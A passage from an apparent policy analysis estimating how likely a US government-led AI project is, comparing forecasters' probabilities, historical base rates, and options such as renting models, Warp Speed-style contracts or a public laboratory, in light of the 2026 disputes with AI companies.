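| Route | Probability | A reason participants gave against it |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led group of several laboratories | 14% | Rival companies may not work well together |
| One private contractor | 9% | The government won't want to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory from start to finish | 4% | Such laboratories are far behind in chips and talent |
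| Company nationalised partway through | 4% | Officials may not recognise the crucial training run in time |
| Company compelled by law to build it | 3% | Companies are already trying to build it |

Participants thought cooperation was about three times as likely as the last two routes combined. They gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a successful project, so the overall chance of a successful project under such control is about 16%.

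Past cases gave a higher estimate than 34%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney collected 35 American innovations in five overlapping groups. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of the AI developments, and none of the cases involved nationalisation. Giving each group equal weight produced an estimate of 59%. Participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but stayed well below 59%. Four thought AI might advance too quickly for a slow government to organise a project.

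The participants behind the 34% figure disagreed a lot. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. On average, participants' 90% confidence intervals ran from 11% to 61%. Talking to each other barely changed their minds. The group was also small, and 15 of the 26 people invited did not take part. Several participants pointed out that the government might care more about a more powerful system that came after the one they were forecasting, in which case a project could begin later.

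A 2025 column in the Washington Examiner, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, nevertheless concluded that the workshop had confirmed a new Manhattan Project was "not feasible". But a 34% chance is about one in three, which is too high to call infeasible. The workshop also took place before the disputes of 2026, which gave the government practice in controlling AI companies without running a project.

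### Renting, contracting or building a public laboratory

The simplest alternative to a takeover is for the government to buy access to models like any other customer. It can switch suppliers when a better model appears, and leave investors to pay for failures. But it has to accept or negotiate the supplier's terms, and it can't decide what the company builds next. That may be good enough for office work and for military systems that need reliability more than the newest model. It works less well for cyberwarfare, where having a slightly more capable model may matter a great deal.

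A contract can give officials more control by specifying what a company must build, where it works and who receives the result. The *Washington Examiner* column proposes copying Operation Warp Speed, in which the government paid several competing companies to develop and manufacture Covid-19 vaccines. For AI, the government would set targets, coordinate computing power and guard against spies. Regulators already knew how to test whether a vaccine was safe and worked, an advantage that an AI programme would lack.

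A contract also leaves the company free to refuse. A refusal matters much less when the government has several suppliers, as it did in February, than it would if only one company could build what the government wanted.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, proposes a third option in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, in which the government owns data centres and builds its own models while strictly regulating private companies. Public employees could then study dangerous models first-hand, judge contractors' claims and provide an alternative if a company refused to cooperate. The paper suggests they would also cost less than contractors because they would believe in the mission.

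Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing, calls the last claim "patently absurd", because people with the right skills can earn far more elsewhere. He adds that the government's existing supercomputing programmes depend heavily on private contractors, and that duplicating the industry's infrastructure would be enormously expensive. He thinks a public laboratory could not stay close enough to the largest companies to study frontier models of its own.

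Those objections are strongest against a laboratory that has to lead the field. A laboratory that accepted being some months behind could start from published models, although the best one is Chinese. It could also inspect companies' unreleased models if Congress gave it a legal right of access. For perhaps a few billion dollars a year, it would give the government expertise and a fallback supplier, but not control of frontier AI.

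The events of 2026 make renting and contracting, with more conditions attached, the most likely path, because officials twice chose a quicker and cheaper tool than a takeover. In February the administration apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act, as Lawfare reported, and excluded Anthropic instead. In June export controls were enough to win security commitments over Fable 5.

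Political support for a takeover is also weak. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned in February that using the Act against American companies would destroy the bipartisan agreement that keeps it in force, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). A disaster, or evidence that China was about to pull ahead, could quickly change this. Five of the eleven workshop participants thought a military rival's breakthrough would make compulsion more likely. Unless Congress had already decided how to pay the owners and keep the staff, officials would have to work that out during the emergency.
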